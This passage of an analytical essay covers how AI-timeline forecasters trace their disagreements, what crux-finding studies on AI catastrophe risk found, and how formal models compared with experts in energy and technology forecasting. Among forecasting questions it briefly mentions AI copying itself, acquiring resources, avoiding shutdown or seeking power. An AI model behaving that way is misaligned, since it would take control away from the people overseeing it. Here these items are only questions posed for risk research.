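S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, and the sum covers every such set. f(S) is the model's answer when the inputs in S have Ben's values and the rest have Anna's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. An exact calculation for n inputs needs 2ⁿ runs of the model. That is four runs for the two inputs in Anna and Ben's case, but over eight billion for the 33 parameters that Kwa counted in the AI Futures Model. A random sample of orders is usually good enough.

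Swapping is useful even when two forecasters get the same date. Carla enters a gap of 24 and a rate of 1.0, so she also gets 24 years. Good evidence that the rate is 1.0 would halve Anna's forecast to 12 years and leave Carla's unchanged.

The source of the input values also matters. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares tournament forecasters' values with the defaults in one of Epoch AI's models, which give a median of 2036 for transformative AI. The defaults extend past trends and don't represent the overall view of Epoch's staff, so the comparison shows how the forecasters' values differ from those trends, not from other people's views.

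### Three forecasters and one model

In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave a median date for full coding automation of late 2029 with Kokotajlo's inputs and late 2030 with Lifland's. Lifland then moved his median to mid-2032. The different inputs accounted for about one year of the roughly two and a half years between late 2029 and mid-2032. The rest came from Lifland's final adjustment, which swapping inputs in the model would not have revealed.

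In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave these all-things-considered forecasts for the Automated Coder:

| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters nearly agreed on how soon an Automated Coder could arrive. Their medians differed by up to 26 months and their 90% dates by up to 40 years, so they mainly disagreed about the chance of a very long delay. To find the source of this disagreement, they would have to swap whole probability distributions and see how the results change, for example the chance of no Automated Coder by 2035.

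The project's three-input uplift model gives some idea of what could separate the medians. With Kokotajlo's values, it gives May 2028. The next table shows how far a single input would have to move, with the other two kept at his values, to produce his colleagues' median dates. The table's values are calculated, not the ones Halstead and Lifland chose.

| Date to reach | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Coding uplift today | Uplift required |
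|---|---|---|---|
| May 2028 (Kokotajlo's values) | 5 months | 2 | 20 |
| January 2029 (Halstead's median) | 6.8 months | 1.34 | 57 |
| January 2030 (Lifland's median) | 9.7 months | 1.06 | 295 |

A required uplift of 295 is hard to believe when the full model's median is 32, and an uplift today of 1.06 is near the bottom of METR's results. The doubling time is therefore the most plausible single source of disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland. Kokotajlo mentions that Lifland thinks the doubling time is longer than the surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest.

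Several smaller differences could have the same effect. A doubling time of 7 months, a current uplift of 1.5 and a required uplift of 32 would also give a forecast of early 2030. Shapley attribution would assign about 10 months of the delay to the doubling time, 6 to the current uplift and 4 to the required uplift.

The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months, rather than the surveys' 3.5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Comparing their settings therefore understates how far apart their own impressions were.

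### Three hours in 2023

People can also trace a disagreement through discussion. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, spent three hours discussing in writing when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra's median estimate was 13 years, Kokotajlo's 4 and Erdil's 40.

Cotra and Kokotajlo started from her Bio Anchors model with Davidson's additions, so they could compare inputs directly. Kokotajlo thought training would take a few orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra did, because he gave less weight to the comparison with the brain and expected training on short tasks to be nearly enough. Cotra had come to agree about short tasks, but she thought AI was bad at learning new skills from a few examples and at handling strange situations. She expected that fixing this would take larger systems and more engineering.

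This modest difference had a large effect on their dates because companies could raise spending on training quickly for only a few more years before having to wait for new chip factories and data centres. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would reach the milestone before that slowdown, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Cotra remarked that 25% and 50% differ by one bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about.

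Erdil accepted much of the model but trusted it less than Cotra did, a difference that comparing their inputs would not have revealed. He gave a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and find that Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. He said his forecast would have been close to Cotra's if he had been sure of this. His median was much later because he saw no other clear route to such AI if the model was wrong in some important way.

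Kokotajlo then described six stages, ending with superintelligence in late 2026, and asked what probability each of them would give to AGI (human-level AI) by 2027 if events reached each stage. The table omits the sixth stage because it is superintelligence itself.

| If this had happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can use a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
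| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose AI agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a model that plays some new games decently | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: AI roughly doubles researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does basically all of a lab's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Cotra's probability rises fairly steadily, while most of Erdil's increase comes at the last step. Cotra's questions about this revealed that Erdil had taken the last step to mean that AI could do nearly all the work of running an AI company. If it could do only the research, he would give a much lower figure and might hardly change his estimate at all. They had seemed to agree about the last step only because they read it differently. They disagreed about whether AI that automates research can soon do everything else, a question that came up again in November 2026.

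### Questions that might bring two camps together

Larger studies have looked for cruxes about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, a question their participants disagreed about even more than forecasters disagree about timelines. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

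Some critics thought the two sides hadn't engaged enough, so the institute ran a more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The participants debated online and in moderated video calls, and looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

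The participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts and chose four for closer study. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the difference between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, roughly 5%.

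That seems very little after eight weeks, but the rules of probability limit how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A sceptic who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can consistently expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because their possible future estimates must average out to today's.

The same rule implies that two people can expect the answer to a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about what the answer will be. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both see a 20% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030. If it does, they will move to 45% and 3%. If it doesn't, they will move to 20% and 0.5%. The gap between them will be either 42 points or 19.5, and the average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the original 24. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters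 had often agreed about short-term AI developments, which helps explain why short-term questions were weak cruxes.

The project did more to locate the disagreement than to reduce it. Both groups were confident that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. They also gave similar chances of AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried. But they disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

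The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group would learn most from progress on making AI systems safe, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI actually seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups would learn a lot from knowing whether their own peers had changed their minds.

A companion study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), tried to produce better questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, and wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then said how likely each event was and how it would affect their own estimate. The table gives the highest scores in a comparison with popular questions from forecasting websites. A score of 100% would mean a question was as informative as learning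 whether AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet or jobs | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.7% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.6% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.4% |
| Best of the popular questions: success in aligning superintelligent AI | 0.3% |

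Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But even the best question in the table scored only about 6%. The eight raters were also all relatively sceptical, and they made many of their forecasts quickly.

### Disagreements with no input to swap

A shared model can reveal only the disagreements that its structure can represent. Suppose Carla actually agrees with Ben about the gap and the rate, but expects 16 years of real-world testing before AI that is good at research becomes good at everything else. The model has no input for testing, so she enters a gap of 24 instead of 8 to make it produce her date. Swapping inputs then makes the gap appear to explain the whole difference between their forecasts, and Ben may spend years gathering evidence about the gap that won't change her forecast.

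A real example is the step from superhuman AI research to general superhuman ability, which Tadepalli says is in dispute. The AI Futures Model treats this as one more research milestone, so METR's November 2026 report on faster progress at Anthropic brings the model's dates forward without resolving doubts about the step. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests one reason for doubt, which is that a travel-booking agent or a self-driving car has to fail in real conditions to learn from its failures. That takes time and needs people who are willing to be test subjects.

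Leaving things out can also make a model's dates too late. In January 2026, Lifland subtracted a year and a half from the model's date for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, because the model leaves out AI's help with chip research and the wider economy.

Davidson offers a more detailed way to sort the November evidence, by splitting the feedback from AI to AI research into three stages:

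| Stage | How the evidence changed Davidson's view |
|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour adds to total research effort | Slightly stronger, but a shortage of computing power could still limit the speed-up later |
| More research effort produces better AI | A bit stronger |

Given this split, someone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI supplied much extra labour has to believe either that research effort now produces more progress than before or that something else increased, such as hiring or computing power for experiments. Tadepalli believes the second and argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power.

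Davidson's stages help people find where they disagree about whether AI research will keep accelerating. But all three stages concern AI research, so they don't isolate the step that Tadepalli says is in dispute. A modeller could add an input for that step, such as the number of years of data collection and testing that faster AI research can't shorten. Carla could then enter 16 and Ben 0, and swapping those values would show that this input is the source of their disagreement.

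A shared model can show where forecasters disagree only if both sides can state their views in its terms. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* recommends putting your own probabilities into somebody else's breakdown of a question, but warns that people who disagree often think in different basic concepts. For example, Erdil doubted that any such model had captured what mattered, and it would be hard to express that doubt as a number of years.

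### Whether anyone changed their mind

Searching for cruxes has changed few minds. In the eight-week project, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited growing government and public attention to AI risk, which was unrelated to the debates. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

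Scientists who have run experiments with their opponents report somewhat more change in beliefs. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. These scientists could collect new data together, whereas people arguing about what AI will be like in 2100 have to wait for theirs.

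Cotra and Erdil both changed their forecasts after the 2023 dialogue, but because of later events. By early 2025, AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as Cotra expected on tasks that take people a few hours, and she moved her forecast much earlier. She said it would have matched Kokotajlo's if useful personal assistants had also appeared, as she had expected. Kokotajlo had never expected them so soon, so the two had found another crux. Erdil moved his median from 40 years away to 30, and mentioned AI companies' revenue in particular. During the dialogue, he had agreed that different evidence, a demonstration that AI could quickly learn an unfamiliar kind of video game, would probably change his view substantially.

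The clearest change of mind was Tadepalli's, and it came from examining an input he had used himself. He had first endorsed METR's findings after entering a sevenfold speed-up of researchers' work in a model by Greenblatt and getting a 1.6-fold speed-up of AI progress. He then worked out that a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up frontier AI, which seemed absurd to him.

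OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 in their work, and Greenblatt's model then gives 1.10 to 1.12 for AI progress as a whole. The comparison isn't quite fair, since GPT-5.2 was already useful and the researchers work at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher. But he and anyone who still believes in the sevenfold speed-up now know what they disagree about, and Anthropic could ask its own staff OpenAI's question.

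Kokotajlo and Erdil have also agreed on a test. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, has many ideas for machine-learning experiments but needs engineers to carry them out. In a comment on *AI Timelines* after the dialogue, he wrote that AI would probably be able to replace those engineers within four years, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within fifteen. According to Kokotajlo, Erdil will move towards his view if this happens in time, and otherwise he will move towards Erdil's.

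## How formal models have done against expert judgment in energy, technology and AI

Kokotajlo and Erdil may have to wait years for the result of their test, but researchers have already checked thousands of forecasts of energy use and technology costs. Big models of entire energy systems have forecast poorly. In one systematic comparison, simple curves fitted to past costs did better than experts, although technology improved faster than either predicted.

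### Energy use in the year 2000

In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist Ascher reviewed fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that accuracy depended mainly on a forecast's core assumptions, such as whether birth rates would keep falling, and much less on the method for working out their consequences. Forecasters also tended to keep an assumption after newer data had contradicted it, a habit he called assumption drag.

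Energy forecasters often made predictions for the year 2000, and *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares those predictions with actual energy use. The United States used 103 exajoules that year, less than almost any forecaster had thought plausible.

| Forecast | Method | Exajoules in 2000 | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupree and West, before the 1973 oil embargo | Past trend | 201 | 95% |
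| Dupree, 1975 | Trend adjusted for higher prices and new policies | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Equations fitted to economic data | 168 | 63% |
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends, engineering and judgment | 141 | 37% |

Dupree and West assumed that energy use would keep growing in step with the economy, as it had for decades. After the embargo, Americans learned to produce more with less energy, and energy use no longer kept pace with the economy. Hudson and Jorgenson made their forecast after the embargo and got the prices of oil and electricity about right, but their consumption figure was more than 60% too high. Forecasts of this type give the right consumption only if the modeller enters prices several times higher than the real ones. The error therefore came from the equations, which allowed for too little change in technology.

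The 1963 forecast was almost exactly right for 1980, because energy use grew faster than predicted in the 1960s and then much more slowly after the embargo. That match could easily have misled anyone who checked the forecast in 1980, since they would have had good reason to trust its figure for 2000.

One well-known scenario, by the physicist Amory Lovins, did get total energy use in 2000 almost exactly right. Lovins drew on many engineering calculations to argue that the country could prosper on far less energy. But he had energy use falling by 2000, when it was actually rising, and he expected no nuclear power. Experts' opinions of his analysis depended on their politics. In a survey that Craig and colleagues cite, those who favoured nuclear power and economic growth gave it an E, the lowest grade, and those who favoured conservation gave it an A−. This weakens the suggestion that readers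 should trust only models with broad expert support.

More complex methods did not generally help. Armstrong (1978), in *Forecasting with Econometric Methods*, asked 21 experts in econometrics, the statistical modelling of economies, whether such methods forecast more accurately. Although 72% said yes, he found little support for this in 41 published studies. Models can do well over shorter periods, when less has time to change. For example, the California energy commission's forecasts of peak electricity demand from 1988 onwards were generally within 5%.

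### A seven-year study and a hand calculator

The clearest case of a model that reproduced its inputs comes from a study of the world's energy future by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna. The study ran from 1973 to 1980, took over 225 person-years of work and cost about $6.5 million. It used three linked computer models, which covered energy demand, energy supply and the wider economy. The results included detailed projections to 2030, and one widely publicised conclusion implied that the world had to build a nuclear power station every few days for fifty years.

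Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to study these models. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983), he reproduced most of the supply projections with a hand calculator. For oil in a region that included Western Europe and Japan, the inputs were the costs of three grades (about $12, $20 and $26 a barrel), the amount of each in the ground, and yearly limits on extraction and imports. Keepin used up the cheapest oil first, at the maximum rate allowed, then moved on to the next grade and added the maximum imports.

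His curves matched the published results almost perfectly, and so did similar ones for gas, coal and uranium. They also matched in almost every case in the low-growth scenario, although he had wondered whether they would match only under high economic growth, where demand might push every source to its limit. The limits the modellers entered had effectively determined the results.

The projections also depended on tiny differences in cost. Fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, had a large role because the inputs gave them a 2% cost advantage 25 years into the future, and nobody can predict costs decades ahead to within 2%. The supply model chose the cheapest way to meet demand, so a small change in costs could abruptly change its results. If two kinds of power station cost 100 and 102 per unit of electricity, such a model builds as many of the cheaper kind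 as it can. If the more expensive kind then becomes 3% cheaper, the model builds as many of that kind as it can instead.

Keepin took the study's demand figures as given, so his calculation did not test how well the modellers had projected demand. Defenders of the study objected that he had examined only its quantitative scenarios. He acknowledged this and praised much of the other work. A model can also be useful even if somebody can reproduce it by hand. The more serious problem was that the study called its conclusions robust. According to Keepin's *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), the study left out standard sensitivity tests and did not cite early work that had revealed the problem. Keepin and the sociologist Brian Wynne brought the criticism to a wider audience in *Nature* that year.

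In a test that looks similar, Kwa's small model gave roughly the same dates as the much larger AI Futures Model. But Kwa still needed an equation for how AI speeds up research, and its consequences were more than a list of his inputs. An auditor can tell the two situations apart by first trying Keepin's method, which is to plot the inputs and check whether they already give the result.

### Arbitrary numbers in climate economics

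In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck made a related charge against the models that governments use to price the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. He argued that modellers could get nearly any result they wanted, and that the models made their choices seem more precise than they were. One of those choices is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 1.5% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $23 today, while at 4.5% it counts as about $1.20. Modellers also have to choose a formula that turns degrees of warming into lost output, and there is almost no evidence about the economic effects of very large warming.

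Modellers such as John Weyant replied that the models were still useful for tracing how assumptions lead to results and for comparing policies. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock added that regulators need some figure for the cost of carbon, so the remedy is to improve the models. Both sides are partly right, because a model can show that the discount rate changes the answer almost twentyfold but not which rate is correct.

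Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly about the chance of a climate catastrophe. That would make the guesswork more obvious, but it would improve the forecast only if the experts were more accurate than the model. Nobody can check this for catastrophes, but researchers have checked it for the cost of technologies.

### Curves fitted to past costs

Two simple laws describe how technologies get cheaper. Moore's law, in its general form, has the cost fall by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in the 1930s, has it fall by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

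- Moore: cost = a × e^(−bt)
- Wright: cost = a × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total produced so far, and a, b and w are constants that the forecaster fits to past data.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For every possible starting year, they fitted each law to the data available by then and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind.

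The laws with more parameters did worse. One that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past costs well but predicted later costs with such large and erratic errors that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Another, with one extra parameter, did poorly over long periods. This is overfitting, in which an equation is flexible enough to match chance patterns in the data that won't recur.

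Errors grew steadily the further ahead the forecasts went. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift, so each year brings the average decline plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent and typically of size K, the variance of a forecast made τ years ahead from m years of data is

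K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true rate of decline. With 15 years of data and shocks of 10%, a forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.3 after five years and 2 after twenty. Farmer and Lafond's full version also lets successive shocks be related. When they tested it on 53 technologies, the errors followed the predicted pattern.

When a forecast extends further into the future than its data extend into the past, error in the estimated growth rate affects it more than surprises along the way. METR's time horizons go back about seven years, so this applies to a forecast for the late 2030s, even if the underlying growth rate is constant.

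### When the two laws disagree

Moore's law implies that costs fall over time regardless of production, whereas Wright's law ties the fall to production. The two are hard to tell apart in past data. Solar output has grown 44% a year for thirty years, doubling about every 1.9 years. If each doubling cuts the cost of solar power by 20%, the cost falls about 11% a year, and a forecaster who looked only at cost over time would attribute this steady fall to Moore's law. But if growth in production slowed to 10% a year, Wright's law would predict a fall of only 3% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%.

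For the same reason, agreement between the two laws is weak evidence that either is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually had the same direction and a similar size. AI forecasters have the same difficulty. Extrapolating a trend in time gives the same forecast as extrapolating a trend in effective compute as long as effective compute keeps growing at its present rate, but the forecasts will differ if investment slows.

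The other assumptions behind a cost curve can also matter as much as the rate of learning. *The structure of technological learning* examined equipment for making hydrogen from water and found that different reasonable assumptions, for instance about whether experience in one country lowers costs in another, gave materially different projections even when the rate of learning was the same.

### Experts against curves

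Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took specialists' estimates and ranges for the future costs of six energy technologies from surveys. They then generated forecasts from four versions of the two laws, using only data from before each forecast date, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

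The curves' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, CMCC's summary of the study, reports that the curves' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. The researchers cautioned that six related technologies over at most ten years can't show that curves are better in general.

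Wind power specialists showed the same bias in surveys. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that in 2015 they predicted much higher costs than actually occurred over the next five years, and that by 2020 they had halved their cost forecasts for 2050.

Experts do better when they are asked about what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. The forecaster then uses cost data from similar technologies to turn these ratings into a rate of learning. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. Modellers of AI could similarly ask researchers which of their tasks from last week an AI could have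 done, instead of when AI will replace them.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) used a version of Wright's law that includes an estimate of its own error. In earlier tests of this method on 50 technologies, with about 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, the actual errors closely matched the estimated ones. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. But these tests used the real figures for later production. A forecaster in 2005 would have had to guess how many solar panels the world would install by 2020, so real forecasts would have been less accurate.

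Large climate-economy models did far worse on solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. After ten years, the cost would be nearly four times its actual level under the average projection, and more than two and a half times under even the most optimistic.

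Many of these models use Wright's law too. But without restrictions, a model that minimizes the cost of the energy system can project solar panels being installed at an absurd rate, so modellers limit the rate of installation and set a floor below which costs can't fall. They have no good evidence for where to put a floor, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors they chose. These limits and floors all made solar power look more expensive. The teams called their results projections, not forecasts, but governments used them to plan.

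### Why some models did better

The successful curves have only two or three constants, which forecasters fit to data. Researchers can test them on dozens of technologies and thousands of past dates, so their error ranges come from actual forecast errors rather than a modeller's judgment. The IIASA study needed thousands of numbers to describe a single case, the whole world, and researchers had no other cases to test it on.

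A simple model fitted to data can still fail badly. Dupree and West's forecast was about as simple as Moore's law and rested on decades of figures, but they had only one relationship in one country and no record of how often such relationships stop holding. Craig and colleagues borrow four conditions for trusting a model's predictions. The modelled system must be observable, there must be plenty of accurate data on it, its structure must stay the same over time, and it must not depend on conditions the model omits. Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, but energy use over several decades does not meet the last two.

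The evidence for cost curves also comes from a favourable sample of technologies. Nagy and colleagues used every technology for which they found at least ten years of continuous data, which probably excludes many that failed early. Way and colleagues note that the cost of most technologies barely changes over time, and that nuclear power has become more expensive. A forecaster therefore has to identify which technologies are improving before a curve is much help.

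By these standards, the measured parts of models of AI progress do fairly well. The price of computation has a long record, and AI is plainly improving. But backcasts can't test the models' most important claim, that AI will take over its own development, because that would change the structure that produced the past data.

### Who saw recent AI progress coming

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

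| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
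| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The forecast about mathematics came from a survey of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and was wrong by about 28 years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. His forecasts on the two tests in the table were higher than those of most experts and superforecasters, but were still much too low.

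These errors are less independent than they look in the table. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. It did, so anyone who had expected a return to the older trend predicted progress that was too slow on nearly every question. If progress had slowed, the same people would have looked right. Todd's rule for company leaders is also imprecise. He found that what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, "three years" could mean anything from three to nine years.

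Other comparisons are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in its survey was 40% for FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill, but too high on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier forecasting tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in other measures, including computing power. A ranking of forecasters therefore depends on which questions the grader picks.

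People were also too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about how AI would rank in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could have fallen within more than half of them.

AI has no equivalent of the comparison between experts and cost curves, but time horizons allow a rough one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, as in METR's long-run trend, it would have reached one hour by April 2026. At the faster pace since 2024, doubling every three and a half months, it would have reached four hours. The actual figure was about three hours, though METR had revised its tests in the meantime. Extrapolating the recent trend would have beaten most of the forecasters,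 while extrapolating the long-run trend would have done worse than they did, but choosing which trend to use was a matter of judgment.

The more elaborate AI models have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, as the forecasters did. Bio Anchors assumed growth that was too slow, and the AI Futures Model underestimated the speed-up implied by METR's November 2026 estimate. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress, and it is the forecast that its own writers have graded most carefully.

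### What the grading of a scenario measures

Lifland and Kokotajlo expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario. For example, in the scenario OpenAI's value rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and June 2025. The actual rise lasted until October, taking six months instead of two, so its pace was about a third.

Their overall figure of 65% in February 2026 depended on how they averaged. They got 58% to 66% when they weighted each category of prediction equally, and a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they weighted each prediction equally. They had reasons to prefer the lower figures, but the choice of weighting changed the result about as much as the new data that led Lifland and colleagues to report 70% to 90% in August.

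The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue at the end of the year was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, against the $38 billion predicted for the leading company. AI's uplift to research seemed behind schedule mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

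The writers chose most of these predictions, such as revenue, company values and benchmark scores, to fill out a story rather than taking them from the timelines model, so a good grade for the scenario does not show that the model's equations are accurate. Time horizons are the exception, but their result depends on which curve is used for comparison. Progress in 2025 was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken curve in the graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared.

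The scenario also described the timeline its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast, so events could run at 80% of its pace and still match that forecast. Its record is nonetheless good compared with the superforecasters', and it deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to grade. This record is evidence that these forecasters understood AI well, and weaker evidence that their simulation helped them.

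### Early dates based on the brain

Some much older forecasts now look impressive. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2029. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive, with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will replace all of a company's human researchers during 2027, both forecasts will have been close.

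Kurzweil used the same method that Moravec had used in 1988 to arrive at a date of 2010. Both estimated the brain's computing power and extended the trend in the price of computation. Moravec put the brain at about 10¹³ operations a second and Kurzweil at about 10¹⁶. That thousandfold difference is ten doublings, or 15 years if computing power doubles every 18 months, which accounts for most of the gap between their dates. Nobody in 1999 could show which estimate was right, and Carlsmith's later range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, includes both. Anyone who cites Kurzweil as proof that the method works is choosing the brain estimate after seeing how things turned out.

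Legg's forecast is not a separate success for the method, because he formed his view after reading Kurzweil. There were also many other forecasts to choose from, so one could be close by chance. If 20 people each picked a year at random between 2010 and 2070, and the right answer was well inside that period, the chance that at least one of them would land within two years of it is about 82%.

To judge the method fairly, a researcher would need to find all the forecasts that used it, including the forgotten ones. This is hard because, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains, old forecasts are often too vague to grade, seldom include a degree of confidence and rarely come with a simple baseline for comparison. Kurzweil's forecast is easier to grade than most. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would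 pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person through conversation, and the two men wrote down the rules.
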